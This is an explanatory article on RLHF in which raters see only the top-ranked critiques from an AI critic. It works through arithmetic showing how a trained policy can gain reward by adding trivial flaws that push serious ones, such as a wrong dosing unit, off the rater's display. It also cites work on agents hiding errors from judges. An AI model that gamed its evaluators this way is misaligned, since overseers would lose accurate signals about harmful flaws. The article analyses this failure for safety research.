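# Training AI models on human ratings when raters see only the top-ranked critiques

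## How do critiques shown to raters become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then steers the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they often can't do when answers are long or technical. Some developers have therefore tried giving raters an AI critic, a model that lists flaws in the answer. A critic can write more than a rater has time to check. If a ranking step then selects a few critiques to show the rater, a flaw described only in the others won't affect the rating unless the rater finds it unaided.

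In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT writes a Python function that should open a file, given its path, but refuse any file outside the directory /safedir. The function tests whether the path begins with the text "/safedir". A file in a directory called /safedir_old passes that test, and so does a link inside /safedir that points somewhere else. CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model, caught the mistake. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind CriticGPT, also shows the model's other complaints about the function, that it opens the file in read mode only and that its error message could leak internal details. The paper adds that the critic overstates how serious these issues are.

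Now suppose the rater's screen has room for two comments, and the ranking puts the two overstated ones on top. A rater who relies on the list marks the function down for its file mode and its error message. The security hole costs the model nothing. (The cut is hypothetical. OpenAI's example hides none of the comments.)

### From an answer to a reward

The full loop has eight steps.

1. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt *x* and writes an answer *y*.
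2. The critic takes in both and writes a number of critiques. A critique is one written claim that the answer contains a particular flaw. Sampling involves some randomness, so repeats are common.
3. Software removes the duplicates.
4. A ranking score, one number per critique, puts the remaining critiques in order.
5. A cutoff decides which of them the rater gets. The critiques it hides form the tail.
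6. The rater reads the answer and the displayed critiques, then gives a score or picks the better of two answers.
7. A reward model learns to predict these ratings from *x* and *y*.
8. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the predicted rating, *R(x, y)*, goes up.

Much information is lost between steps 6 and 7, because the reward model normally takes only the prompt and the answer as input, and critiques influence it only through the rating. If the cutoff hides a critique that would have lowered the rating from 6 to 4, the training data record a 6. Comparisons carry even less information than ratings. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), where *R* is the reward model's score. If A scores one point higher than B, A wins about 73% of the time. Training fits these scores to the raters' observed choices. Saunders,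 Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, note that a person may spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Here the measure is the predicted rating and the goal is a good answer, and the predicted rating can fail to match the answer's quality wherever raters reliably miss something. In September 2026, Scale Labs described a case of this in training against rubrics (weighted lists of criteria that a judge model applies), where the judge's scores kept rising while true quality fell.

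Saunders and colleagues raised a related concern in a passage they label highly speculative. A model might be able to produce good answers but unable to explain to a human why some worse answer is worse. Training would then do nothing to discourage the worse answer, and the model would drift toward output that merely looks good. Showing raters only the top-ranked critiques can cause the same problem when the critic has written the explanation but it ranks too low for the rater to see.

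### Why give raters critiques at all?

Checking a stated flaw is usually easier than finding one. A rater with a critique can go to one line and see whether the claim holds, instead of searching the whole answer for a problem of unknown kind. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review answers that averaged no more than about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The median critique took them about fifty minutes to write. That is a lot of work for one short program, and RLHF needs many thousands of ratings.

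Critiques are not always easier to judge than answers. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to confirm a critique that makes an obscure claim. Saunders and colleagues concede that for some questions, such as how to solve climate change, judging the critique may take as much expertise as judging the answer. Still, in both studies, raters with a critic's help caught more flaws than raters without one.

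Critique assistance is the simplest case of recursive reward modeling, a plan set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues. Developers train one agent on a task narrow enough for people to judge, use that agent to help people judge a harder task, train the next agent on the assisted judgments, and repeat. In the loop above, the critic is the first agent and the policy is the next one. Under this plan, the breakdown of the evaluation must be exhaustive, because the new agent may optimize any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. In a formulation borrowed from complexity theory, Saunders and colleagues say training should find an answer for which no critique exists that a human would recognize as valid. With a cutoff, the answer only has to have no such critique among the few that raters see, and some bad answers can meet that requirement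 too.

### How two systems built their lists

Saunders and colleagues worked on summaries of short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles. Their critic wrote eight critiques of each summary, at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1 (a higher temperature makes the output more varied). The researchers removed duplicates, sorted the rest by what they call a helpfulness score, and showed raters the whole list with the scores. Raters could click on a critique to adopt it as their own and then edit it.

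The helpfulness score comes from the same model that writes the critiques. The researchers trained it on human yes-or-no labels for whether a critique is valid and helpful. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A score of 0.9 therefore means that a labeler would very probably accept the critique.

Raters saw every critique that survived de-duplication, so strictly speaking the experiment had no tail. But Saunders and colleagues also publish sample lists with scores and human labels, which show what a cutoff would do. One list concerns a summary of the measures Los Angeles took against the coronavirus. The summary wrongly implies that the city used a Navy hospital ship to move people away from infection hotspots. The last two columns apply two invented cutoffs to the list's eight critiques.

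| Critique, paraphrased | Score | Human label | Top three only | Score of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sentence is off topic | 0.892 | helpful | shown | shown |
| Article does not say the ship moved people from hotspots | 0.779 | helpful | shown | shown |
| Includes extraneous information | 0.654 | helpful | shown | shown |
| Much of the information is unnecessary | 0.514 | helpful | hidden | shown |
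| Ship has nothing to do with the question | 0.507 | not helpful | hidden | shown |
| Mentions facts beyond the question | 0.390 | helpful | hidden | hidden |
| Something is inaccurate and should go | 0.264 | not helpful | hidden | hidden |
| First sentence needs rephrasing | 0.155 | helpful | hidden | hidden |

The one specific factual error comes second, behind a complaint about relevance. A rater who saw only the top critique would have missed it.

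De-duplication can't be relied on either. In another published list, all five critiques of a summary of a speech on human rights point out the same misspelling, "principals" for "principles". Two of them differ only by a full stop, so the filter evidently removed little beyond exact repeats. A rater limited to the top three would have read the same correction three times. The cutoff would have hidden nothing of value in this case, since the other two critiques repeat the correction. Showing raters more of the list doesn't reveal flaws that the critic never mentions.

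McAleese and colleagues score whole lists. Their critic writes a document in which each comment hangs on a highlighted passage of code. (They call the whole document a critique; each highlighted problem with its comment is one critique in the sense of step 2.) The search begins by forcing the critic to highlight some passage, and samples four continuations. A reward model, trained on contractors' rankings of such documents, scores the four and keeps the best two. The critic must then add another highlight to each of these, again with four continuations apiece, and so on for four rounds. That makes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

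*reward-model score + λ × number of highlights*

where λ is a bonus that the researchers set by hand. A larger λ buys a longer list. They tried four values, which gave lists of about two, three, four and five highlights on average, and used the setting with four for most of their results. Put another way, a longer candidate beats a shorter one when the extra comment lowers the reward-model score by less than λ. Any problem that appears only in the losing candidates stays out of the rater's sight, so this method does have a tail, though nobody ever writes it down as a ranked list.

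Neither group trained the answering policy on the assisted ratings. Saunders and colleagues suggest this as a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues assume that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting data will produce a better policy, but they note that this assumption might fail if critics introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. They say the ideal experiment would be to run a separate RLHF loop for each balance between missed bugs and false alarms, but they judged that prohibitively expensive. The two studies therefore show how to build a list of critiques and how people use it, but the effect on a policy is inferred.

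### Two kinds of cutoff

A count cap shows the top *k* critiques regardless of quality, while a score threshold shows every critique above a fixed value. On the coronavirus summary, a threshold of 0.5 shows five critiques, two more than a cap of three. A human labeler rejected one of those five and accepted two that the threshold hides.

The choice between a cap and a threshold can affect training because it changes how well raters can tell answers apart. Under a cap of three critiques, an answer with three flaws and an answer with thirty can produce lists of the same length, so a rater who judges by the list alone may find little to choose between them. A threshold keeps that difference visible, but the lists for poor answers can be very long. It also hides any flaw whose critiques always score just below it, even when the answer has no other flaws and a cap would have had room for it. Developers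 can also set a threshold in words. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes steering OpenAI's code reviewer with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

### What the ranking score may measure

The top critique describes the worst flaw only if the score tracks severity, meaning how much harm the flaw does. Scores often track confidence (the probability that the critique is true) or salience (how easily a reader sees and grasps the point) instead.

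The helpfulness score in Saunders and colleagues mostly reflects confidence. A correct remark about spelling and a correct remark about a false claim can both receive the same "yes" label. The researchers suspected that their score might favor nitpicks (true but trivial critiques) over severe ones, and they expected a model trained on severity to do better. Labelers had graded many critiques as minor, medium, major or critical, which was a start toward such a model, but the display did not use those grades. Each level was meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, so one critical flaw would be worth about eight minor ones.

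The reward-model score in McAleese and colleagues combines several qualities, because it predicts which document contractors would rank highest overall. The contractors were told to favor accuracy, completeness and brevity and to avoid nitpicks. Severity affects the score through completeness, because contractors had to say whether the critic had missed any clear and severe problem. But they often disagreed about which of two documents was better, unless they had a known bug to check against, so some of the score must reflect taste. The format also favors salient problems, because each comment must be attached to a passage. OpenAI acknowledged that its work concentrated on errors with a single location, although real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

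Ranking critiques by an average score can unintentionally put a minor problem above a serious one. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests one reward for critics that averages six criteria: whether the feedback is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. The reward is used to train the critic, not to choose which critiques people see, but a developer could easily reuse such a score for ranking. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 1. A polished critique of a trivial flaw that scores 0 for importance and 1 for everything else averages 0.83. A critique of a serious but diffuse problem might score 1 for importance, faithfulness and comprehensiveness and 0.5 for the other three. It would average 0.75 and rank lower.

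Trębacz and colleagues combine severity and confidence explicitly. Their reviewer should report the findings that maximize

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.*

Two invented examples, in minutes of an engineer's time, show how the calculation works. A small bug is 99% certain, would save 3 minutes, takes 1 minute to verify and would waste 5 if false, so its value is 2.97 − 1 − 0.05, or about +1.9. A possible security hole is 15% certain, would save 200 minutes, takes 25 to verify and would waste 10 if false, so its value is 30 − 25 − 8.5, or −3.5. The reviewer therefore reports the small bug and omits the possible hole. That may well be right for a busy engineer, and Trębacz and colleagues say they gave up some detection to earn developers' trust. When a rating trains a model, however, omitting a real flaw can do more harm, because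 a flaw that goes unpenalized can return in every later answer.

### How common is the setup?

AI laboratories have said more about the components of this process than about how they combine them. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labeling. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists model-written critiques as a way to strengthen human raters, and warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might defer to the assistant every time.

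Much of the work has meanwhile moved to AI graders. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The fact-checker matched the reference label 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the study used the AI's rating wherever its confidence was high and a majority vote of unassisted people for the other 280 sentences. People in such an arrangement see only about one case in seven, and a critic from the same family of models is least reliable on those cases.

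xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals" and gives no further detail. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes people out at a later stage: human critiques help to train a reward model that writes critiques of its own, and that model then grades answers without human help.

For code, Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI uses automated checks during training and keeps them separate from the reviewer its engineers use. The training checks are allowed to be over-sensitive because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but the reviewer has to be selective or people stop reading it. They write that using a single verifier for both jobs "risks failure in both". A developer who trains on ratings from people who saw only a short, selective list of critiques is close to using one verifier for both. None of these laboratories has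 described training on such ratings in production or ruled it out.

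## Which flaws lose their penalty when the list is cut?

In the absence of a training experiment, a calculation can show what the policy stands to gain from fixing each flaw. It needs three numbers for each flaw *i* in an answer. The first, *vᵢ*, is how many points the flaw takes off the rating once the rater knows about it. The display probability, *dᵢ*, is the chance that the critiques on display include one describing the flaw. If they don't, the rater may still find the flaw unaided, with probability *uᵢ*. The expected penalty is

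*vᵢ × (dᵢ + (1 − dᵢ) × uᵢ)*

For example, if a flaw with a 3-point penalty appears on the display 20% of the time, and raters find it 10% of the time when it doesn't, its average penalty is 3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.84 points, a little over a quarter of the full penalty.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that *u* is zero, so raters rely entirely on the display. This exaggerates the problem, because raters do catch some flaws themselves. We also assume that penalties are additive, that *vᵢ* equals the real harm done by flaw *i*, and that the critic writes one correct critique per flaw, which the rater accepts.

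### One answer with five flaws

Suppose a user asks for a guide to dosing a medicine by body weight, with a short script that calculates the dose. The policy's answer has five flaws, with a total harm of 6.0 points. The last three columns of the table show how much the rating would have changed if the policy had avoided only the flaw in that row.

| Flaw | Ranking score | Harm | Top three by score | Score of 0.7 or more | Top three by harm |
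|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt heading | 0.95 | 0.2 | −2.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Missing citation | 0.90 | 0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Wordiness | 0.80 | 0.3 | −2.7 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong unit in the dose table | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Unhandled edge case in the script | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.7 |
| *Penalty on the whole answer* | | *6.0* | *1.0* | *1.0* | *5.5* |

The rater sees only the top three critiques by score, which are about the heading, the citation and the wordiness, and takes off 1.0 point. The wrong unit could put someone in hospital, but the policy gets no penalty for it and no reward for correcting it, since the rater sees the same three critiques either way.

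Correcting the heading slightly improves the answer but lowers its rating by 2.8 points. The critique of the heading disappears, so raters now see the critique of the wrong unit, and the penalty rises to 0.5 + 0.3 + 3 = 3.8.

If the display shows the three most harmful flaws instead, the penalty is 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5, close to the true total. Correcting the wrong unit now earns 2.7 points.

### The replacement rule

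The negative numbers in the table all follow from one rule. Number the flaws by ranking score, so that a cap of *k* displays flaws 1 to *k* and the penalty is *v₁ + … + vₖ*. Removing a displayed flaw *j* takes *vⱼ* off the penalty and lets flaw *k* + 1 move up, so the rating changes by

*vⱼ − vₖ₊₁*

If the tail is empty, nothing moves up and the policy earns the full *vⱼ*. Removing a hidden flaw earns zero.

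By the same reasoning, a new flaw with harm *a* that ranks among the top *k* pushes flaw *k* off a full display and changes the penalty by *a − vₖ*. When flaws are ranked by harm, the new flaw is at least as harmful as the one it displaces, so adding a flaw never raises the rating. Adding a flaw can raise the rating under a ranking by salience, because the new flaw may displace a more harmful one.

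A version of the dosing guide that has only the wrong unit and the edge case gets a penalty of 5.0, since both critiques fit on the display. Adding the misspelt heading raises the penalty to 5.2, as it should. Dropping the citation as well pushes the edge-case critique off the display, and the penalty falls to 3.7. Making the text wordy then pushes off the wrong-unit critique too, leaving a penalty of 1.0. The answer now contains more harm than at the start but scores 4.0 points higher. If some sampled answers happen to contain more nitpicks and score better for it, reinforcement learning will make such answers more common, even if no model plans this.

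Correcting a flaw can't lower the rating if every displayed flaw is at least as harmful as the flaw that would replace it, so the ranking by harm doesn't have to be perfect. But even a perfect ranking leaves some flaws unpenalized. If an answer has twenty flaws of harm 1 each and raters see only three, the penalty is 3 instead of 20. The policy could remove seventeen flaws one after another without improving its rating, and only the last three corrections would raise it.

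If raters sometimes find hidden flaws unaided, removing a displayed flaw changes the rating by *vⱼ − vₖ₊₁ × (1 − uₖ₊₁)*, because raters were already deducting part of the penalty for the flaw that moves into the list. Suppose raters spot the wrong unit 30% of the time. Correcting the unit then raises the rating by 0.9 points, while correcting the heading lowers it by 1.9 points instead of 2.8. Raters would have to spot the wrong unit about 93% of the time for the heading correction to leave the rating unchanged.

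A single flaw can also have several critiques. Saunders and colleagues list critiques of a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family background, and the five with the highest scores (0.921 to 0.948) are all about the missing names of the children. If the policy learned to include the names, all five critiques would disappear, and with a cap of three, three others would move up at once. Correcting one flaw can therefore expose several others, in which case the policy gains *vⱼ* minus the combined harm of everything that moves up.

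### A cap and a threshold go wrong in different ways

Under a score threshold, whether raters see a flaw depends only on that flaw's own score, so correcting the heading raises the rating by 0.2 whatever else the answer contains. No correction lowers the rating, and adding a decoy flaw doesn't hide the other flaws. A threshold is clearly better than a cap in these respects.

With a threshold of 0.7, a policy gets a perfect rating once it corrects the visible flaws, which are the heading, the citation and the wordiness. The wrong unit and the edge case remain and together cause 5.0 points of harm, but correcting them would not raise the rating. Under a cap, a policy gets a perfect rating only by removing every flaw the critic can find.

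A cap gives the right answer a perfect rating but can penalize steps toward it. Whether training gets past the penalized steps depends on how the incentives change as it proceeds. A threshold rewards every visible step but stops rewarding improvement too early.

Real scores are noisier than the ones in the table, so a threshold separates flaws somewhat less sharply. In Saunders and colleagues, the five critiques of the misspelling "principals" score from 0.127 to 0.730, and three of them pass a threshold of 0.5. If the critic had written only one of the five, chosen at random, the misspelling would have had a display probability of 0.6.

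The same noise will sometimes put a serious flaw on the list raters see. If one wording in ten gets the wrong unit past the threshold, the expected penalty for that flaw is 0.3 points. This is better than no penalty, but it is only one and a half times the penalty for the misspelt heading, even though the wrong unit does fifteen times as much harm.

### Do real rankings put minor flaws first?

Cutting the list would matter little if the ranking scores reflected how harmful each flaw is. But Saunders and colleagues suspected, after a disappointing experiment, that their helpfulness score favored nitpicks. They had pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one that a labeler had written to mislead. Their critic wrote several critiques of each answer, and they expected the honest answer's highest helpfulness score to be the lower of the two. Accuracy improved as the critic wrote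 more critiques, but it leveled off below what they got by simply asking the model whether the answer had any flaws. A preference for nitpicks would explain this, since even a good answer can attract a complaint that is trivial but certainly true. The researchers suggested this explanation but didn't test it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a cutoff. People judged the validity and severity of critiques, and the researchers used those judgments to choose between answers. In one version, people saw eight critiques of each answer, and the most severe valid one counted. In another, they saw only the critique with the highest helpfulness score out of eight. The researchers chose better answers when people saw all eight. The top-scoring critique still worked better than a single unselected one, so ranking helped, but cutting the list to one lost information about which answer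 was better.

The samples printed in the paper allow a rough check of the helpfulness score. In thirty assisted reviews, labelers adopted 38 of the critic's critiques, sometimes after editing them, and graded how severe each flaw was. The score averages 0.41 for the 23 critiques graded minor or medium, and 0.57 for the 15 graded major or critical. The sample is small and leaves out every critique that labelers ignored, but it suggests that the score loosely follows severity, with many exceptions, and isn't systematically higher for nitpicks. One exception concerns an article about a woman whose conversion to Judaism was revoked by a rabbi because she wore pants and left her hair uncovered. A labeler deliberately left those reasons out of the summary, and the critique that supplied them scored 0.23. Some critiques graded medium scored as high as 0.85.

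Newer systems try to rank by severity explicitly, though what they compute may be something else. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, describe an AI reviewer for scientific papers that shows authors only the top few weaknesses. Before ranking, a second AI agent argues the author's side, and weaknesses that it rebuts drop out. This removes roughly half of them, so the system has a threshold as well as a cap. The survivors get the score

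*0.5 × category impact + 0.3 × validity + 0.2 × strength of evidence*

Category impact measures how often a type of complaint appears in meta-reviews, the summaries used to make conference decisions, relative to how often ordinary reviewers make it. Zou and colleagues estimated it from more than 15,000 papers. But every weakness in a category gets the same value, so the formula doesn't account for how much harm a particular flaw does. Suppose a paper's experiments draw two complaints. One, about a missing error bar, is fully valid and well evidenced. The other is about a possible leak of test data into training, which the author agent accepts only in part and on moderate evidence. If full marks count as 1 and partial marks as 0.5, the missing error bar scores 0.25 higher and ranks above the possible leak.

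However, *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) found that both human reviewers and AI reviewing systems usually mention critical flaws before minor ones. It compared five AI systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. Its measure gives a critical flaw a weight of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1, divides each weight by log₂(position + 1), and divides the sum of the results by the sum for the best possible order. Humans averaged 0.975 and one of the AI systems, CycleReviewer, 0.969.

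Those figures sound closer to perfect than they are because the scale is compressed. For a review with two critical flaws and three minor ones, the worst possible order, with all the minor flaws first, still scores 0.82. Putting one critical flaw first and the other fourth scores 0.96, even though a cap of three would hide the second critical flaw. The measure also describes the order in which a reviewer writes its points. Critiques sampled separately have no such order, so the ranking score has to supply one.

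Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that capable models can choose points that matter. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, they had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could each raise at most five points per paper. On a scale from 0 to 2, the scientists gave the models' correct points an average significance of between 1.53 and 1.61. The best human reviewer of each paper, who had no limit, averaged 1.39. However, a short list should average higher than a long one if its author starts with the most important points, and the averages don't show what the models left out. Kim and colleagues also list excessive criticism of minor issues as one of the models' recurring weaknesses.

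A flaw can also be missing from the display because the critic never mentioned it. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) measured how many known issues AI code reviewers report and found little difference by severity, with 35.4% of low-severity issues reported and 37.7% of critical ones. Development teams disagree about which minor issues deserve a comment, which lowers the measured share for those issues, so the true gap may be even smaller. If these tools supplied the critiques, more than six in ten critical bugs would have no chance of being displayed, even before any cutoff.

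Ranking by harm is hard partly because people disagree about harm. When two of the scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance (at three levels) only 60% of the time. A ranking model trained on such labels will learn correctness more reliably than importance. Models that grade severity without special training have trouble too:

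- *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) looked at papers in finance and accounting. The model's judgments of correctness and exposition helped to predict which papers would be published, but its judgments of originality and significance carried no information. Its overall score mixed the two kinds and so diluted the useful part.
- *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that ranks problems in software interfaces. When its developers asked a model to rate severity on a three-point or five-point scale, too many problems got the same rating. They had the model put the problems in order relative to each other instead. With tied ratings, a cap would have had to choose among equals by some other rule.

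On this evidence, rankings tend to place serious flaws higher, but with frequent exceptions. A single exception at the wrong place in the list is enough to make a correction lower the model's reward.

### What the reward model learns

The calculations so far concern one rater and one display, but the policy gets its reward from the reward model, whose input leaves out the critiques. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that influences people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model. They had in mind things like who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed, but the set of critiques on the rater's screen also fits the definition.

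If raters give numerical scores and the reward model fits them by least squares, its prediction converges on the average over the hidden context, which here is the display each rater saw. The reward model therefore learns the expected penalty in the formula above. A flaw that appears in a fifth of the displays gets a fifth of its full penalty, plus whatever penalty comes from raters who find it unaided.

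Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on comparisons, rather than scores, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives, regardless of how strongly raters prefer it. Suppose answer P has the wrong unit, which the display includes 30% of the time, and answer Q has only a missing citation, which the display always includes. On average P loses 0.9 points and Q loses 0.5, so a model trained on scores ranks Q higher. But if the same raters compare the two answers, they see no fault in P 70% of the time and choose it, so a model trained on their choices ranks P higher. Comparisons can therefore penalize a serious but only occasionally displayed flaw even less than scores do.

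Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two methods produce the same order if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer. A cutoff affects some answers more than others. The rating of an answer with a dangerous flaw near the cutoff can change by three points from one display to the next, while the rating of a clean answer hardly changes.

Reward models have an advantage over a single rater because they generalize from one answer to another. Under a cap, the rater can see a wrong unit in answers with few nitpicks but not in answers with many. If it is visible in half the answers that contain one, a reward model that can recognize wrong units might learn to take off about 1.5 points for them, even in answers where the rater saw nothing. A more powerful reward model could undo this by learning that wrong units lower the rating only when there are few nitpicks. Under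 a threshold, a reward model may have nothing to generalize from, because if critiques about units always score below 0.7, no rating in the dataset reflects a wrong unit.

Developers might be able to detect part of the problem from the ratings themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they trained a separate model on each kind of comparison, the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. On the mixture, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that something outside the answers was influencing the raters. The same method could flag a flaw that appears on some displays and not on others, because the ratings of that answer would be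 spread out. It would miss a flaw that never appears, because that flaw would not affect the ratings.

### Comparing two answers with full displays

Comparisons lose even more information when both answers have enough critiques to fill the display. Suppose raters compare the dosing guide with a version that has the same misspelt heading, missing citation and wordiness but no other flaws. The original contains 6.0 points of harm and the other version 1.0. The displays are identical, so raters who rely on them will split evenly, and the reward model will learn that the two answers are equally good. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm the even split. If raters saw every critique, the standard formula for comparisons predicts that the five-point gap would give the safer version about 99% of the votes.

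In other pairs, raters usually favor the worse version. When they compare the original guide with a copy that corrects only the misspelled heading, the visible penalties are 1.0 for the original and 3.8 for the corrected copy. By the same formula, the original wins about 94% of the time.

Raters who know that the list is incomplete might try to allow for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies a similar situation, in which an agent installing software can hide error messages from the person judging it. Standard reward learning wrongly assumes that the person saw everything. The paper also models what the person could see and any suspicion that a missing message means a hidden error. A rater with a cut list could similarly mark an answer down for flaws that may have been left out. But when both answers' lists fill the display, the rater can't tell which answer has the worse hidden flaws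 and would have to mark both down equally, which wouldn't change the comparison.

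## Do hidden flaws surface once the visible ones are fixed?

Under a count cap, the problem may correct itself. Each answer gets its own list of critiques, so when the policy stops making the flaws that used to fill the top slots, lower-ranked critiques move up and raters begin to penalize the flaws they describe. In the dosing guide, three nitpicks keep the critique of the wrong unit off the list raters see, but it appears as soon as the policy avoids any one of those three flaws. If this always happened, cutting the list would only change the order in which the policy learns to fix its flaws, so it might fix serious ones late but would still fix them.

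### How clean does an answer have to be?

Suppose raters see three critiques, and a serious flaw always has exactly one critique of its own. Raters see that critique if no more than two others rank above it. The number above it varies from answer to answer. If the higher-ranked critiques turn up independently of each other, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the serious flaw's display probability is

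*e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)*

where *m* is the average number of higher-ranked critiques. The three terms in the bracket stand for answers with none, one and two of them.

When an average of six critiques rank above the serious flaw, raters see it 6% of the time. They see it 42% of the time when the average is three, and 92% when it is one. If the flaw should carry a 3-point penalty, the expected penalty is 0.19 points at an average of six, 1.27 at three and 2.76 at one. Early reductions help less than later ones. Cutting the average from six to five raises the chance that raters see the flaw only to 12%, while cutting it from three to two raises that chance from 42% to 68%.

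This assumes that a better policy can remove the complaints that fill the top-ranked slots. But some critics find fault with any answer, so they produce filler, meaning complaints that appear whatever the policy does. The table shows how often raters see the serious flaw when some filler also ranks above it.

| Average number of avoidable critiques above the flaw | No filler | One filler critique | Two | Three or more |
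|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 42% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 92% | 74% | 37% | 0% |

Three filler critiques are enough to hide the flaw permanently. Spurious critiques are especially persistent filler, because the answer contains nothing to fix, and they take up a slot even if the rater rejects them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example from a system in which one model reviews another's solutions to math problems. The reviewer rejected a correct count of 17 circles after a mistaken appeal to the nine-point circle, a standard result in geometry, and the other model changed its answer to 7. This case was chosen for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such critiques occur.

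The number of higher-ranked critiques can also vary widely between prompts. If half of all prompts average one and the other half average eleven, the overall average is still six, but raters see the serious flaw about 46% of the time, compared with 6% if every prompt averaged six. Nearly all of those sightings come from the half with fewer critiques. This makes hidden flaws more likely to surface, provided the serious flaw occurs in answers with few other flaws. It may not, because hard prompts probably lead to both more nitpicks and more serious flaws. The serious flaw would then be most common where the list of critiques is longest.

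Under a score threshold, no flaw surfaces in this way, because fixing other flaws doesn't change a hidden critique's own score.

### Does training empty the slots?

We have assumed so far that the policy fixes its minor flaws, without explaining why it would. Ratings may not give it a reason to, because fixing a visible flaw lowers the rating if raters then see a worse one in its place.

Suppose each nitpick that raters see lowers the rating by 0.3 points, the serious flaw lowers it by 3 if they see it, and nitpicks always rank higher. In answers with the serious flaw, the average penalty rises from 1.1 points to 2.0 to 3.1 as the average number of nitpicks falls from six to three to one, so fixing nitpicks makes the rating worse. In answers without the serious flaw, the same fixes reduce the penalty from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.3, as they should.

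If the policy changes its habits for all answers alike, the direction of training depends on how common the serious flaw is. At an average of six nitpicks, the two effects cancel out when about 14% of answers contain the flaw. Below that share, training reduces the number of nitpicks, and further reductions get easier because the break-even share rises to 19% at an average of three nitpicks and 50% at an average of one. Above 14%, answers with more nitpicks get higher ratings on average, and the flaw stays hidden.

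So surfacing works best for rare, serious flaws, and it works better when the visible flaws matter more. If each visible flaw lowered the score by 1 point instead of 0.3, the break-even share at an average of six would be 46%.

The process could still work for a common flaw in two ways. An expected penalty of 0.19 points is small, but over long training it might slowly make the flaw rarer, until its share drops below the break-even point. The policy may also stop making the minor errors that draw nitpicks for reasons unrelated to the ratings. For example, a model can learn spelling by training on a great deal of edited text.

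Hidden flaws also surface late because the reward model learned from ratings of earlier answers. If those answers had six nitpicks on average, a simple reward model deducts about 0.19 points for a wrong unit, and it keeps doing so after the policy has cut its nitpicks to one. Raters would deduct 2.76 points on average for the same error in the new answers, but they haven't rated those answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) raises the same concern about labels collected offline, which increasingly describe behavior the model no longer shows. Flaws therefore surface only as often as developers collect new ratings of the current policy's answers.

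A reward model sophisticated enough to learn when raters can see a flaw might shorten the delay before hidden flaws are fully penalized. Out of 10,000 rated answers with the wrong unit, about 620 would have had few enough nitpicks for raters to see the error. From those, the reward model could learn that a wrong unit lowers the rating substantially when the answer is otherwise clean, and apply the full penalty once the policy starts writing clean answers. Early in training, the same ability weakens the penalty.

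### The argument from debate

If the critic picks well, raters may not need the rest of the list. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum contest in which two agents argue by taking turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never gets a full comparison of beaches, prices and climates. All the possible arguments form a tree that is far too large to read, but if both agents are strong, the one branch they choose to argue over is evidence about the whole tree. Under the rules,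 Bob doesn't need to answer everything Alice says and can win by showing that one of her arguments is flawed.

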